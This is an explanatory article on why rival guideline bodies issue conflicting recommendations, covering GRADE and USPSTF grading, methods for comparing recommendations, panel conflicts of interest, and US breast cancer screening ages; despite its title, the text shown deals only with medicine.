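# Conflicting Recommendations from Rival Guideline Bodies, in Medicine and in AI Safety

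## Guideline bodies and what a recommendation contains

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for care. Before writing it, a panel weighs the benefits of each option against its harms and draws on a systematic review, in which reviewers search for all the relevant studies using a method they set in advance. Several organisations often publish guidelines on the same question, and their advice can differ.

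Three US guideline bodies give different advice on whether a healthy woman of 42 should have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that can show a cancer too small to feel. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that grades preventive services, recommends one every two years (*Breast Cancer*, 2024). The American College of Radiology (ACR) recommends one every year (*Mammography Saves Lives*). The American College of Physicians (ACP) recommends that her doctor first discuss the benefits and harms with her and order the scan only if she wants it (*Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females*, 2026).

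### Who issues guidelines

A guideline body is any organisation that publishes recommendations for practitioners. The USPSTF is a government panel. The ACR and the American College of Physicians (ACP) are professional societies, which doctors join and pay for. The ACP is the largest specialty society in the United States, with 163,000 internists, subspecialists and medical students as members by its own count (*New guidance from ACP...*, 2026). Charities such as the American Cancer Society, which has its own screening ages, also issue advice, as does the World Health Organization. Outside medicine, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization issue many of the recommendations, and in artificial intelligence, companies and government institutes publish their own safety recommendations.

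The kind of guideline body affects the question its panel asks. According to AcademyHealth, a US association of health researchers, specialists start from a disease and from people already at risk of it, whereas the USPSTF asks whether a service does more good than harm for people without symptoms (*The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). Radiologists and generalists can therefore both be rigorous while answering different questions.

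The USPSTF's members declared in their 2024 statement that their recommendations were independent of the US government, but the health secretary appoints them. Reuters, in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026), reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had named eight of the sixteen members in September 2026, after a Supreme Court decision affirmed the secretary's authority over the panel. At the panel's meeting in November 2026, according to a Washington Post report that AcademyHealth cites, some members said department officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation. The members were told that the changes were editorial, but not all of them accepted this.

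No guideline body has authority over the others, and nobody has the job of settling disagreements between them. Their standing comes from different sources, such as a government appointment, a membership, donors, or a reputation for careful method. One body may choose to endorse another's advice, as the American Academy of Family Physicians did with the USPSTF's 2016 recommendation on breast cancer screening, or to reject it. When the ACP published its advice in April 2026, the ACR and the Society of Breast Imaging issued a joint statement complaining of "outdated and hyperbolic information", according to The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. The complaint had no formal effect on the ACP's advice. Doctors are also free to follow any of these bodies, although the USPSTF's grades determine which services most US insurers must cover without a copay.

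### The parts of a recommendation

The USPSTF's advice on mammograms fits in one sentence, but it has several parts that a reader has to separate to compare it with another body's advice.

The first part is the population, here women aged 40 to 74 at average risk and without symptoms. "Average risk" excludes women who have a high-risk gene variant such as BRCA1 or BRCA2, had high-dose radiation to the chest at a young age, or have had breast cancer or a high-risk lesion on an earlier biopsy. Separate advice covers these women. A woman whose mother had breast cancer still counts as average, as does a woman with dense breasts, though both have a raised risk. The American College of Physicians defined average risk in nearly the same way. The Associated Press noted in *When should you get a mammogram?* (2026) that breast cancer is so common that it is hard to know who is average.

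The next part is the action, a screening mammogram, either ordinary digital or the newer three-dimensional type. It does not include an extra ultrasound or MRI scan. The recommendation also gives the numbers a doctor uses to decide when to act, which here are a starting age of 40, a last age of 74 and an interval of two years. In other fields the number might be a blood pressure or a laboratory value.

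The remaining parts of a recommendation are its strength, meaning how firmly the panel advises the action, and the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident the panel is that the estimated effect is close to the true one. The USPSTF graded its mammogram advice B and rated its certainty moderate.

A change in one part of a recommendation can change the others. The Congressional Research Service, in *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, gives the example of colorectal cancer screening, which the USPSTF grades B for adults aged 45 to 49, A from 50 to 75 and C after that. Reporting only that "the USPSTF recommends colorectal screening" leaves out that the grade is C for a patient of 80.

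### GRADE: certainty and strength on separate scales

Many guideline bodies rate the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of the evidence behind it using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group began to develop in 2000. Older grading systems often combined the two ratings, and the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) treats their separation as the method's defining feature.

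*When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of certainty. At high certainty, the panel is very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is.

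A panel rates the evidence on each outcome separately, so the evidence on deaths may rank higher than the evidence on side effects, and then gives an overall rating. Five things can lower a rating: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, results that disagree with one another, studies of patients or outcomes unlike those in question, too little data for a precise estimate, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Three things can raise it: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and a remaining bias that would, if anything, have hidden the benefit. Preidis and colleagues describe how an American Gastroenterological Association panel relied on this last reason when rating the evidence on probiotics for premature babies. In one trial, nearly half the babies on placebo had picked up the probiotic anyway, which would make the treatment look weaker than it was.

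A recommendation is either strong or conditional (called "weak" in older documents), and either kind can be for or against an action. A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone in the situation should get the treatment, or that nearly everyone should not. A conditional one means that the choice depends on the person, so the clinician has to find out what the patient cares about. Preidis and colleagues note that conditional recommendations for and against a treatment are much the same in practice, because both require that conversation.

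High certainty does not have to lead to a strong recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer. Good trials show that the combination lengthens life by a few months on average but adds harm and burden from the drugs. A panel can be sure of these effects and still make only a conditional recommendation, since some patients would accept the combination and others would refuse it. The reverse, a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, is rarer. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a recent restatement of the method, reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty except in special circumstances.

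### The USPSTF's letters

The USPSTF has its own scale, centered on net benefit, which is the benefit of a service minus its harm when ordinary primary care clinics deliver it. The definitions below come from the USPSTF procedure manual.

| Grade | What the panel concluded | What it asks of the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty that the net benefit is substantial | Offer or provide the service |
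| B | High certainty that the net benefit is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial | Offer or provide the service |
| C | At least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small | Offer it to selected patients, according to their circumstances |
| D | Moderate or high certainty that there is no net benefit, or that harms outweigh benefits | Discourage the service |
| I | The evidence is missing, poor or contradictory, so the balance is unknown | If offering it, make sure the patient understands the uncertainty |

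The I is a statement, not a recommendation, but it is easy to misread as advice against a service. The USPSTF issued one for mammograms from age 75 because no trial had enrolled women that old, and another for extra scans in women with dense breasts. After many members of the public objected to the second, the panel replied that it was advising neither for nor against the scans.

The letters also carry less information than GRADE's paired ratings. A B can mean that the panel is very sure of a moderate benefit, moderately sure of a large one, or, as with mammograms, moderately sure of a moderate one, and a doctor cannot tell which from the letter alone. The two systems also define certainty slightly differently. For the USPSTF, it is the likelihood that the panel's whole assessment of net benefit is correct, whereas GRADE first rates the certainty of the estimate for each outcome.

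### From evidence to advice

A panel starts with the systematic review, and the results usually arrive as relative risks. A relative risk reduction is the share of bad outcomes that a treatment prevents. An absolute risk reduction is the number it prevents among a given number of people, and it depends on how common the outcome was to begin with:

absolute reduction = starting risk × relative reduction

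Suppose a pill cuts heart attacks by 25 percent but causes serious bleeding in 2 of every 1,000 people who take it, whatever their age. Among older smokers, 40 in 1,000 would have a heart attack over ten years without the pill and 30 in 1,000 with it. Among healthy people in their forties, the figures might be 4 and 3. An advertisement could truthfully claim "25 percent fewer heart attacks" for both groups, yet the pill prevents five heart attacks for every bleed it causes among the smokers and only one for every two bleeds in the younger group. This is why the USPSTF instructs members in its manual to give absolute reductions more weight than relative ones.

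The USPSTF relies on pooled results from randomised mammogram trials that began more than 30 years ago. They show 8 percent fewer breast cancer deaths among women aged 39 to 49, 14 percent fewer among women in their fifties and 33 percent fewer among women in their sixties. The estimate for the youngest group is the least certain, because its margin of error runs from a 25 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. Younger women also start from a lower risk, so even an equal percentage reduction would save fewer of them.

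The review found no trial designed to compare different starting ages, and none that directly compared yearly mammograms with mammograms every two years. When trials have shown that a service works but not how best to schedule it, the USPSTF may commission simulation models, which are computer programs that follow imaginary women through life under different schedules. Six modelling teams estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50, with a mammogram every two years until 74, would prevent about 1.3 more breast cancer deaths for every 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening.

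The models also estimated harms. A false positive is a result that suggests disease in someone who does not have it. It causes worry and further tests, sometimes including a biopsy. Screening every two years from age 40 to 74 would produce 1,376 false positives per 1,000 women. The figure exceeds 1,000 because one woman can have several. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have harmed the person. Doctors cannot tell which cancers these are, so most overdiagnosed patients get treatment they do not need. Researchers can only estimate the rate across a population. The middle estimate was 14 cases per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, but individual models ranged from 4 to 37, so that figure is uncertain.

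The panel's choice about women in their forties came down to weighing roughly 1.3 fewer deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women against about 500 more false positives and 2 more overdiagnosed cancers. There is no formula for converting a death into a number of false alarms, so the members have to judge, and they do it by vote. A grade needs the support of two-thirds of the membership, once for the draft and again after public comment. The minutes do not record the count, and members on the losing side cannot publish a minority report, so a doctor who reads "B" cannot see whether the panel was nearly split.

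Some of the value judgments are built into the rules. The USPSTF does not consider a service's cost when grading it, whereas GRADE lets a panel treat cost as a secondary consideration. The USPSTF also accepts weaker evidence for harms than for benefits, reasoning that doctors owe special care to people who feel well. Panels using GRADE are asked to state the values they apply. Guyatt and colleagues tell panels to start with what patients value and to settle on the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. Schünemann and colleagues say that the method still requires judgment and that people applying it will sometimes legitimately disagree.

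The ACP's panel disagreed with the USPSTF about women in their forties. According to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*, the panel drew on the systematic reviews that the USPSTF had used, along with work by Canadian and European bodies, and kept 50 as the starting age for routine screening. The ACP's view is that the harms of screening before 50 may outweigh the uncertain benefits. The disagreement may come partly from how much each panel trusts the models and partly from how heavily each weighs false alarms, but the published documents do not show how much each factor contributed.

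The role of judgment is easier to see in probiotic guidelines, because two panels used similar reviews and the same GRADE method. Preidis and colleagues compared the American Gastroenterological Association's 2020 guideline with the 2023 guideline of a European society for children's digestive medicine. The two did not fully agree on any of the eight conditions for which at least one panel had enough evidence to make a recommendation. For premature babies, the American panel looked at six outcomes, including death from any cause, blood infection and days in hospital, while the European panel concentrated on one severe bowel disease. Trials can measure all of these outcomes, but a panel has to judge which should count. For children with acute gastroenteritis, the American panel conditionally recommended against probiotics, while the European panel conditionally recommended four of them.

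## How to tell whether two recommendations conflict, and why

Two recommendations conflict when they call for different actions from the same practitioner in the same case. Many apparent conflicts are not real, and a reader can often find this out before looking at any evidence, so the procedure below starts with the quick checks.

1. Set the recommendations side by side and write down the population, action, threshold, strength and date of each.
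2. Discard differences that would not change what the practitioner does.
3. If a difference remains, follow both panels' work from the beginning and find the first point at which they parted. They may have asked different questions, searched up to different dates, admitted different studies, counted different outcomes, rated the certainty of evidence differently, or given different weight to harms, cost or regional conditions.
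4. Judge each panel. Check whether it relied on a systematic review, who its members were and how it handled their conflicts of interest.

### Setting recommendations side by side

Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023) formalized the first two steps in *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*. They had coordinated the World Health Organization's May 2020 guidance on chest imaging for COVID-19 and wanted to know how far other bodies agreed with it. Two reviewers independently broke each recommendation down into its population, its action and the alternative to that action, plus its setting and purpose where given. If any of these differed, they treated the two recommendations as answers to different questions. For example, they classed a scan as diagnosis if the person had symptoms and as screening if not.

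The reviewers started with 89 recommendations, from 22 guidelines, that seemed to cover the same topics as the WHO's. Only 44 matched, 43 of them only in part because one body had defined something more broadly than the other. Eight of the 44 agreed with the WHO in both direction and strength, 28 agreed in direction but differed in strength, and eight went in the opposite direction. A difference in strength alone does not put two recommendations in conflict, so at most eight of the original 89 conflicted with the WHO's. The figure of 28 is uncertain because only one of the recommendations stated its strength explicitly. The reviewers inferred the others from their verbs, reading "should" as strong and "consider" as conditional.

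Comparing thresholds takes the same care as comparing populations. Two blood pressure targets may be closer than they look if the panels assumed different ways of taking the reading. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations* (Gupta, Paolucci and colleagues, 2016) compared three asthma guidelines from 2012, one from the Canadian Thoracic Society, a joint British one, and one from the Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), which writes for a worldwide audience. All three panels advised doctors to step up treatment when a patient's asthma was poorly controlled, but they set different thresholds for what counted as "controlled".

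| Sign of poor control | Canadian | GINA | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime symptoms | More than 3 days a week | More than twice a week | More than twice a week |
| Night-time symptoms | 1 or more nights a week | Any | 1 or more nights a week |
| Use of a reliever inhaler | More than 3 doses a week | More than twice a week | More than twice a week |
| Lung function | Below 90% of personal best | Below 80% of predicted or personal best | No criterion |
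| Missed work or school | Any | No criterion | No criterion |

A man with no symptoms whose lungs perform at 85 percent of his personal best has poorly controlled asthma by the Canadian criteria and well-controlled asthma by the other two. A woman who woke up wheezing once in the past month but had no other symptoms meets every guideline's criteria for good control except GINA's. The guidelines really conflict, because doctors following different ones could reasonably prescribe different treatments for the same patient.

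Gupta and colleagues describe a Canadian review of primary care records that rated the same patients by both the Canadian and the GINA criteria. The two sets disagreed about more than half of the patients whose asthma was "in control" by at least one of them. Lung function, missed school or work, and the frequency of daytime symptoms caused most of the disagreement. The review covered only 93 patients, and the figure leaves out the majority, whom both sets rated as poorly controlled. Even so, the panels had little evidence for choosing one cutoff over another. GINA described its criteria for stepping up treatment as a working scheme that nobody had validated.

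### Differences that change little in practice

Much of the apparent disagreement between the probiotic guidelines from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and the European children's society (ESPGHAN) comes from conditions on which only one panel made a recommendation. Preidis and colleagues count eight conditions with a recommendation from at least one panel, but their side-by-side listing contains ten, and on eight of those ten only one panel made a recommendation. For example, only the AGA advised on pouchitis, an inflammation that can follow bowel surgery, and only ESPGHAN advised on infant colic. A doctor treating either condition has just one recommendation to consider, so there is no conflict to resolve.

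That leaves two conditions on which both panels made recommendations. For premature babies, both conditionally recommended probiotics, but the AGA listed thirteen strains or combinations and ESPGHAN only two. One strain, *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* GG, is on both lists, so a hospital that uses it is following both guidelines. For acute gastroenteritis in children, the AGA advised against probiotics as a group, while ESPGHAN recommended four products and advised against two others.

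The AGA's advice on gastroenteritis and ESPGHAN's four recommendations are all conditional, so they call for the same conversation with the family and hardly conflict on paper. Doctors may still treat them differently. Under GRADE, a conditional recommendation against a treatment still implies that many patients will decline it, and a doctor short of time may read one guideline as "no" and the other as "yes". *Heart Failure Management in 2023*, a comparison of international heart failure guidelines, proposes that panels address this problem by publishing, with every weak recommendation, the information a doctor and patient need for the conversation, ideally as a decision aid.

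The conflict is more definite for a child with irritable bowel syndrome, but it is easy to miss because Preidis and colleagues list the two recommendations under different headings. The AGA panel, whose reviewers looked at trials in both adults and children, advised using probiotics for the syndrome only within a clinical trial. ESPGHAN conditionally recommended either of two strains for functional abdominal pain, a category that includes the syndrome, and rated the evidence as moderate. A doctor following the AGA would not prescribe this child a probiotic outside a study, but one following ESPGHAN would discuss it with the parents as an option.

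When one panel makes a strong recommendation and another a conditional one, the strong one may not have better evidence behind it. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined 202 GRADE recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines. Of the 151 strong ones, 96 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies at all. GRADE allows this in five situations. One is a life-threatening illness with no good alternative treatment. The WHO, for instance, strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu. Another is a treatment with a doubtful benefit and a certain harm, which a panel may strongly advise against.

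Chong and colleagues could fit roughly seven in ten of the recommendations based on low- or very-low-certainty evidence into one of the five situations. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are hard to run. But none of the panels named the exception it was using. A reader who finds "strong" beside "low certainty" should look for the reason and, if there is none, treat the recommendation as conditional.

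### Finding where the panels parted

Panels work in roughly the same order, from setting the question to searching for studies, choosing among them, rating the evidence and voting. A difference at an early stage affects every later stage, so the first difference is worth finding. Looking for it also keeps the task manageable, since Oxman, Glasziou and Williams (2008), in *What should clinicians do when faced with conflicting recommendations?*, observe that recommendations can differ for many reasons but only one or two usually matter.

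Guidelines on sore throat conflicted because panels disagreed about how much weight to give rheumatic fever, a rare complication that can damage the heart. Panels in North America, France and Finland advised doctors to do a diagnostic test and let the result decide the treatment, because they thought preventing rheumatic fever was important enough to justify antibiotics. Panels in England, Scotland, the Netherlands and Belgium advised against testing and told doctors to decide on penicillin mainly by how severe the symptoms were. They considered rheumatic fever too rare to outweigh the drawbacks of treating an illness that clears up by itself. Australian guidelines vary the advice by setting, because rheumatic fever is still common in Aboriginal communities. A doctor who knows why the panels disagreed can choose between the guidelines by judging the local risk of rheumatic fever, which is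 much easier than judging which panel was right.

The probiotic panels already differed in how they chose their studies. ESPGHAN considered a product for a given condition only if at least two randomised trials had tested it. The AGA had no such rule, but it excluded open-label trials, in which patients or doctors know who is getting the treatment. A two-trial rule excludes much of the evidence on probiotics. For irritable bowel syndrome alone, the AGA's reviewers found 76 randomised trials of 44 different strains or combinations, and most of the trials that reported a benefit were the only trial of their product. The AGA's rule can exclude a product that several teams have tested, if all the trials were open-label.

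For gastroenteritis, region was probably the more important factor. The AGA gave extra weight to trials from North America, where most of its members practise, and the germs that cause gastroenteritis vary by region. A doctor in Ohio and a doctor in Warsaw could therefore each have good reason to prefer the guideline from their own region.

For premature babies, the AGA panel counted six outcomes and the ESPGHAN panel only one, a severe bowel disease, so more products could qualify for the AGA's list. The AGA also rated the evidence for its chosen products as moderate to high, partly because some combinations cut the odds of the bowel disease by 65 percent, while ESPGHAN rated the evidence for its two products as low. Preidis and colleagues do not say which of these differences mattered most. Preidis led the AGA's evidence review and Szajewska, the second author, led the ESPGHAN paper, so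 they have good information about the causes but also some interest in presenting both guidelines as reasonable.

Gupta and colleagues ruled out one suspected cause of the differences between asthma recommendations, that later panels knew about newer trials. The British panel's search ended around the start of 2010, the Canadian panel's main search in October 2010 and GINA's in June 2012. Gupta and colleagues compared the publication dates of the studies each panel cited with the date of the earliest search, and found that nearly all of the studies were old enough for every panel to have found them. The exceptions were a few recent trials cited by the Canadian panel, which GINA's panel could also have found. The differences must therefore have come mostly from how the panels interpreted the evidence, a job that each had given to only two to four people.

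The panels also decided by different rules. The Canadians took an anonymous vote of the full committee, the British required unanimity within a small working group, and GINA sought consensus or, failing that, a majority. Such rules alone can change a recommendation. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Shekelle and colleagues in which panels with identical members and identical evidence wrote different recommendations under different procedures. When everyone had to agree informally, the panel settled on vaguer statements that nobody objected to.

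Sometimes a reader cannot tell why two recommendations conflict. Yaacoub and colleagues wanted to explain the 36 disagreements they had found, but the published documents did not contain enough about the panels' reasoning. If a panel does not explain how it got from evidence to advice, that is a reason to trust its recommendation less.

### Judging the panel

Oxman and colleagues separate honest differences of judgment from causes of disagreement that should count against a panel, such as overlooking relevant evidence, ignoring outcomes that matter to patients, and having conflicts of interest. They suggest that busy clinicians should prefer guidelines linked to a systematic review and disregard those with a clear conflict of interest. Yaacoub and colleagues scored their 22 COVID-19 guidelines on AGREE II, a standard checklist of guideline quality, and found a median overall score of 21 percent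 and a median of zero for editorial independence. The panels wrote these guidelines in a hurry at the start of the pandemic, so the scores are probably worse than usual.

The clearest research on panel membership concerns mammograms. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) examined twelve guidelines, with 178 physician authors, on routine screening for average-risk women in their forties. All five panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening, as did three of the seven without one. Primary care physicians made up 38 percent of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90 percent on panels that did not. An earlier analysis of the same question, *Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Burda, Holmer and colleagues), found that each additional recent publication on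 breast disease by a guideline's lead author roughly doubled the odds that the panel favoured routine screening.

Twelve guidelines are too few to establish whether panels with a radiologist are more likely to recommend routine screening. Norris and colleagues estimated that such panels had six times the odds of doing so, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity, so the data are compatible with no effect. Even a clear association would not show whether radiologists change the outcome or whether societies that already favour screening are more likely to appoint them.

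The same pattern appears one stage earlier, in the systematic reviews that panels rely on. Raichand, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, graded 59 conclusions from 50 reviews published between 2000 and 2015. Of the conclusions whose corresponding author was a clinician, 63 percent favoured mammography, compared with 32 percent of the rest, most of which came from researchers in public health and epidemiology. Reviewers who declared a relevant financial interest reached a favourable conclusion in six of eight cases, compared with 10 of 32 for those who declared none. The share of favourable conclusions showed no trend over the 15 years, although evidence had accumulated. These groups are small too, and the study did not assess the quality of the reviews, which might explain part of the difference. The results still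 suggest that a panel relying on a systematic review may have inherited the reviewers' judgments.

Industry money seems to explain less of the mammography dispute. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Combs, Tritz and colleagues (2019) looked up the 43 people who wrote seven breast screening documents in a US government database of industry payments. Two-thirds had received nothing. Payments were equally rare among those who favoured more screening and those who favoured later or less frequent screening, according to *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie. Combs and colleagues concluded that such payments probably have little or no influence on these recommendations. The study appeared in the journal of the American College of Radiology, whose own guideline was among those examined. A larger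 limitation is that the database records payments from manufacturers but not what radiologists earn from reading mammograms.

Prostate cancer raises the question of earnings more directly. Jatoi notes in *Clinical practice guidelines and the overuse of health care services* that the Canadian task force's nine-member panel had no urologists and a four-member European oncology panel had only one. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centers, recommended the PSA blood test, which can lead to further procedures by urologists. Jatoi suggests that specialty bias, fee-for-service payment or both may explain the NCCN's advice, but adds that fear of lawsuits may also have played a part. Evidence from so few panels shows only that bias or payment is a plausible explanation.

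There is some evidence across medicine that financial conflicts of interest influence recommendations. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a systematic review from the international network Cochrane, pooled studies of guidelines, drug advisory committees, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device. For guidelines alone the ratio was also 1.26, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, which includes no effect. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared may have differed in other ways, for example by covering different drugs.

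Readers who check for conflicts of interest usually rely on guideline authors' own disclosures, which are often incomplete. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* reports that Mooghali and colleagues checked 270 US physicians who wrote guidelines published in 2020. Only 72 had disclosed their interests accurately, and 37 percent had declared none despite receiving industry payments. The systematic review *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* found undisclosed payments to 32 percent of authors across ten studies that looked for them. US readers can search the database of industry payments themselves.

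How a guideline body handles large payments also matters. The NCCN limits what its panelists may receive, yet *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* reports that some panelists over the limit had taken as much as $214,656 in a single year. The paper also notes that strict limits can exclude experts whose payments are unrelated to the treatments under discussion. The alternative is to keep such experts on the panel but have them sit out the relevant decisions. A reader can look for evidence of either approach in a guideline's methods section.

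The sponsoring organisation is easier to overlook than the panel's members. *The problem with blood pressure guidelines* (2018), by a co-chair of an earlier US blood pressure panel, argues that the governing boards of specialty societies have duties to their organisations that can override the panel's duties. For that reason, the panel had published its 2014 guideline independently. The co-chair had an interest in defending that guideline against a rival, but it is still worth asking of any guideline body who can change a panel's text before publication.

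### Two shortcuts: counting endorsements and following the newest

Most readers do not have time for all this, and two shortcuts are common. One is to follow whatever most guideline bodies recommend. This works only if the bodies reached their conclusions independently, and often they did not. The 2012 asthma guidelines shared committee members, including some in leadership roles, and the Canadian panel deliberately drew on earlier guidelines. Other bodies formally adapt existing guidelines, so two documents that agree may reflect a single judgment. The count also depends on which professions publish guidelines. A doctor who counted the twelve mammography guidelines in the Norris study would have found eight to four in favour of routine screening, but the eight panels had far fewer primary care physicians than the other four.

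It is more informative to look at who endorses a guideline and who declines to. An endorsement from outside the specialty is worth more than another from within it, because outsiders have less to gain. The American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians did not endorse the 2017 blood pressure guideline from two US heart organisations, and released their own. The usual split between specialists and generalists could explain this. It less easily explains why the European Society of Cardiology also declined, though that society writes its own guidelines and may have had other reasons.

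The other shortcut is to follow the newest guideline. This makes sense when important evidence has appeared since the older one was published, but the publication date does not show whether it has. GINA's asthma guideline came out last of the three, in December 2012, and its panel had searched the literature most recently. Yet the latest study it cited for adding a second drug was from 2006, while the Canadian panel, which published eight months earlier, cited work from 2011.

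In April 2024, the USPSTF lowered its recommended starting age for mammograms from 50 to 40, according to Axios' *U.S. panel, cancer groups differ on new breast cancer screening guidelines* (2024). A doctor who always followed the latest advice would have begun offering routine mammograms to women in their forties, then stopped two years later when the American College of Physicians advised starting at 50.

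*International Clinical Practice Guidelines for Acute Deep Vein Thrombosis*, a review of guidelines on blood clots in the deep veins, contains a better rule. Clinicians should ask whether new evidence has appeared since the earlier guideline and whether it is strong enough to justify changing established practice. For mammograms the answer is mostly no, because the two panels drew largely on the same systematic reviews. The doctor who switched would have been following a change of judgment, not a new finding.

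## Breast cancer screening: start at 40, 45 or 50

US guideline bodies agree that a woman at average risk should have a mammogram at least every two years from age 50 to 74. They disagree about whether she should start in her forties, whether to go every year, and when to stop. *Five Ways to Make Sense of Conflicting Screening Mammogram Guidelines*, from the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, counts at least six sets of US guidelines on these questions.

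### Current advice

The table gives the advice of five US bodies and two foreign ones for women at average risk, as of December 2026. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) used to tell doctors to offer mammograms from 40 and start by 50 at the latest. According to The Hospitalist, it now recommends starting at 40. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care suggested in a 2024 draft that screening programmes not routinely include women in their forties, but that any of them who wants a mammogram after hearing the benefits and harms should have one. An expert group convened by the European Commission suggests starting at 45.

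| Guideline body | Starting age | Interval | Stopping age |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF (2024) | 40 | Every 2 years | 74; no advice for or against from 75 |
| American College of Physicians (2026) | 50, or from 40 if she wants it after a discussion | Every 2 years | Discuss stopping from 75, or earlier if life expectancy is limited |
| American Cancer Society (2015) | 45, with the option of 40 | Every year to 54, then every 2 years or every year | When she is in poor health or unlikely to live 10 more years |
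| ACOG | 40 | Every 1 or 2 years | 75 at the earliest, then decide with her doctor (2017 advice) |
| ACR and Society of Breast Imaging | 40 | Every year | None, unless severe illness limits life expectancy |
| Canadian task force (2024 draft) | 50, or from 40 if she wants it | Every 2 to 3 years | 74 |
| European Commission group | 45 | Every 2 or 3 years to 49, every 2 to 69, every 3 to 74 | 74 |

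A woman who followed the American College of Physicians (ACP) guideline and did not ask for earlier screening would have had 13 mammograms by age 74. Under the USPSTF's schedule she would have had 18, and under the ACR's 35. Under the American Cancer Society (ACS) schedule she would have had about 20 if she started at 45 and switched to every two years at 55.

Neither the ACS nor the USPSTF has changed its advice since the dates in the table. The ACS revised its web page in July 2026 but kept the ages from its 2015 guideline. The USPSTF's November 2026 meeting was its first on recommendations since March 2025, according to AcademyHealth, and the three drafts it considered on the opening day covered cervical cancer, alcohol, and depression around childbirth. A different kind of panel will conduct its next review of mammograms. *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*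 (Stein, 2026, for NPR) reports that the members appointed in September include specialists, whereas earlier health secretaries chose experts in preventive care and general medicine.

### How the starting ages moved

In 2015 the ACS raised its starting age to 45 from 40, the age in its previous guideline of 2003 (I.M. Matters, *ACS changes breast cancer screening recommendations for women at average risk*, 2015). Until 2009 the USPSTF recommended a mammogram every one or two years from 40. That year it changed its advice to every two years from 50 to 74 and left women in their forties to decide with their doctors. It confirmed this in 2016, giving screening in the forties a grade of C, meaning a small net benefit. In 2024 it lowered the starting age back to 40 and gave screening from 40 to 74 a B.

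No new trial prompted the 2024 change. The USPSTF cited new computer modelling and a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties of about 2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. The rise is too small to explain the change by itself. Over four years it adds up to about 8 percent more cancers, and if screening prevents the same share of deaths as before, the absolute benefit also grows by about 8 percent. The modelled gain from starting at 40 instead of 50 also rose only slightly, from about one death averted per 1,000 women in 2016 to 1.3 in 2024. The estimated benefit for women in their forties was already close to the line between small and moderate, so a modest increase was enough to make it moderate.

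The USPSTF maintains that it has always judged the benefits of screening women in their forties to outweigh the harms. But in an editor's note to AAFP's *ACS Releases Guideline on Breast Cancer Screening*, Sexton read its C grade differently, telling family doctors that the USPSTF and the ACS agreed that harms probably exceeded benefits below age 45. The USPSTF would have given screening a D if it had reached that conclusion.

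### What the trials show

All of these bodies rely on the same randomised trials, which compared women invited to screening with women who were not. The USPSTF uses the pooled results from its 2016 review because nobody has since run a trial with an unscreened group. A relative risk of 0.92 means that the invited women had 92 percent of the other group's risk of dying from breast cancer.

| Age | Trials | Relative risk of breast cancer death | 95 percent confidence interval |
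|---|---|---|---|
| 39 to 49 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.75 to 1.02 |
| 50 to 59 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 60 to 69 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| 70 to 74 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 to 1.28 |

The interval for the youngest group includes 1, so the trials have not proved that mammograms prevent deaths at that age. It also includes 0.86, the estimate for women in their fifties, so the trials have not shown that mammograms work less well for women in their forties. A later analysis of three Swedish trials, which pooled ages 40 to 74, found a relative risk of 0.85 with an interval of 0.73 to 0.98. That interval excludes 1, but the pooled estimate doesn't show whether the benefit is the same at 42 as at 65.

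None of the trials found that screening lowered the risk of death from all causes. Schonberg, a Harvard internist who supports the ACP's guidance, stressed this to Swift in *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*. It is weaker evidence against screening than it sounds, because breast cancer accounts for a small share of all deaths. Even a real 15 percent reduction in breast cancer deaths would barely change the total, and the trials were too small to detect such a change. The trials' age is a bigger problem. Treatment has improved since, which reduces what a woman gains from an early diagnosis, and so has X-ray equipment, which increases it. Only one of the trials enrolled many Black women, who are about 40 percent more likely than white women to die of the disease.

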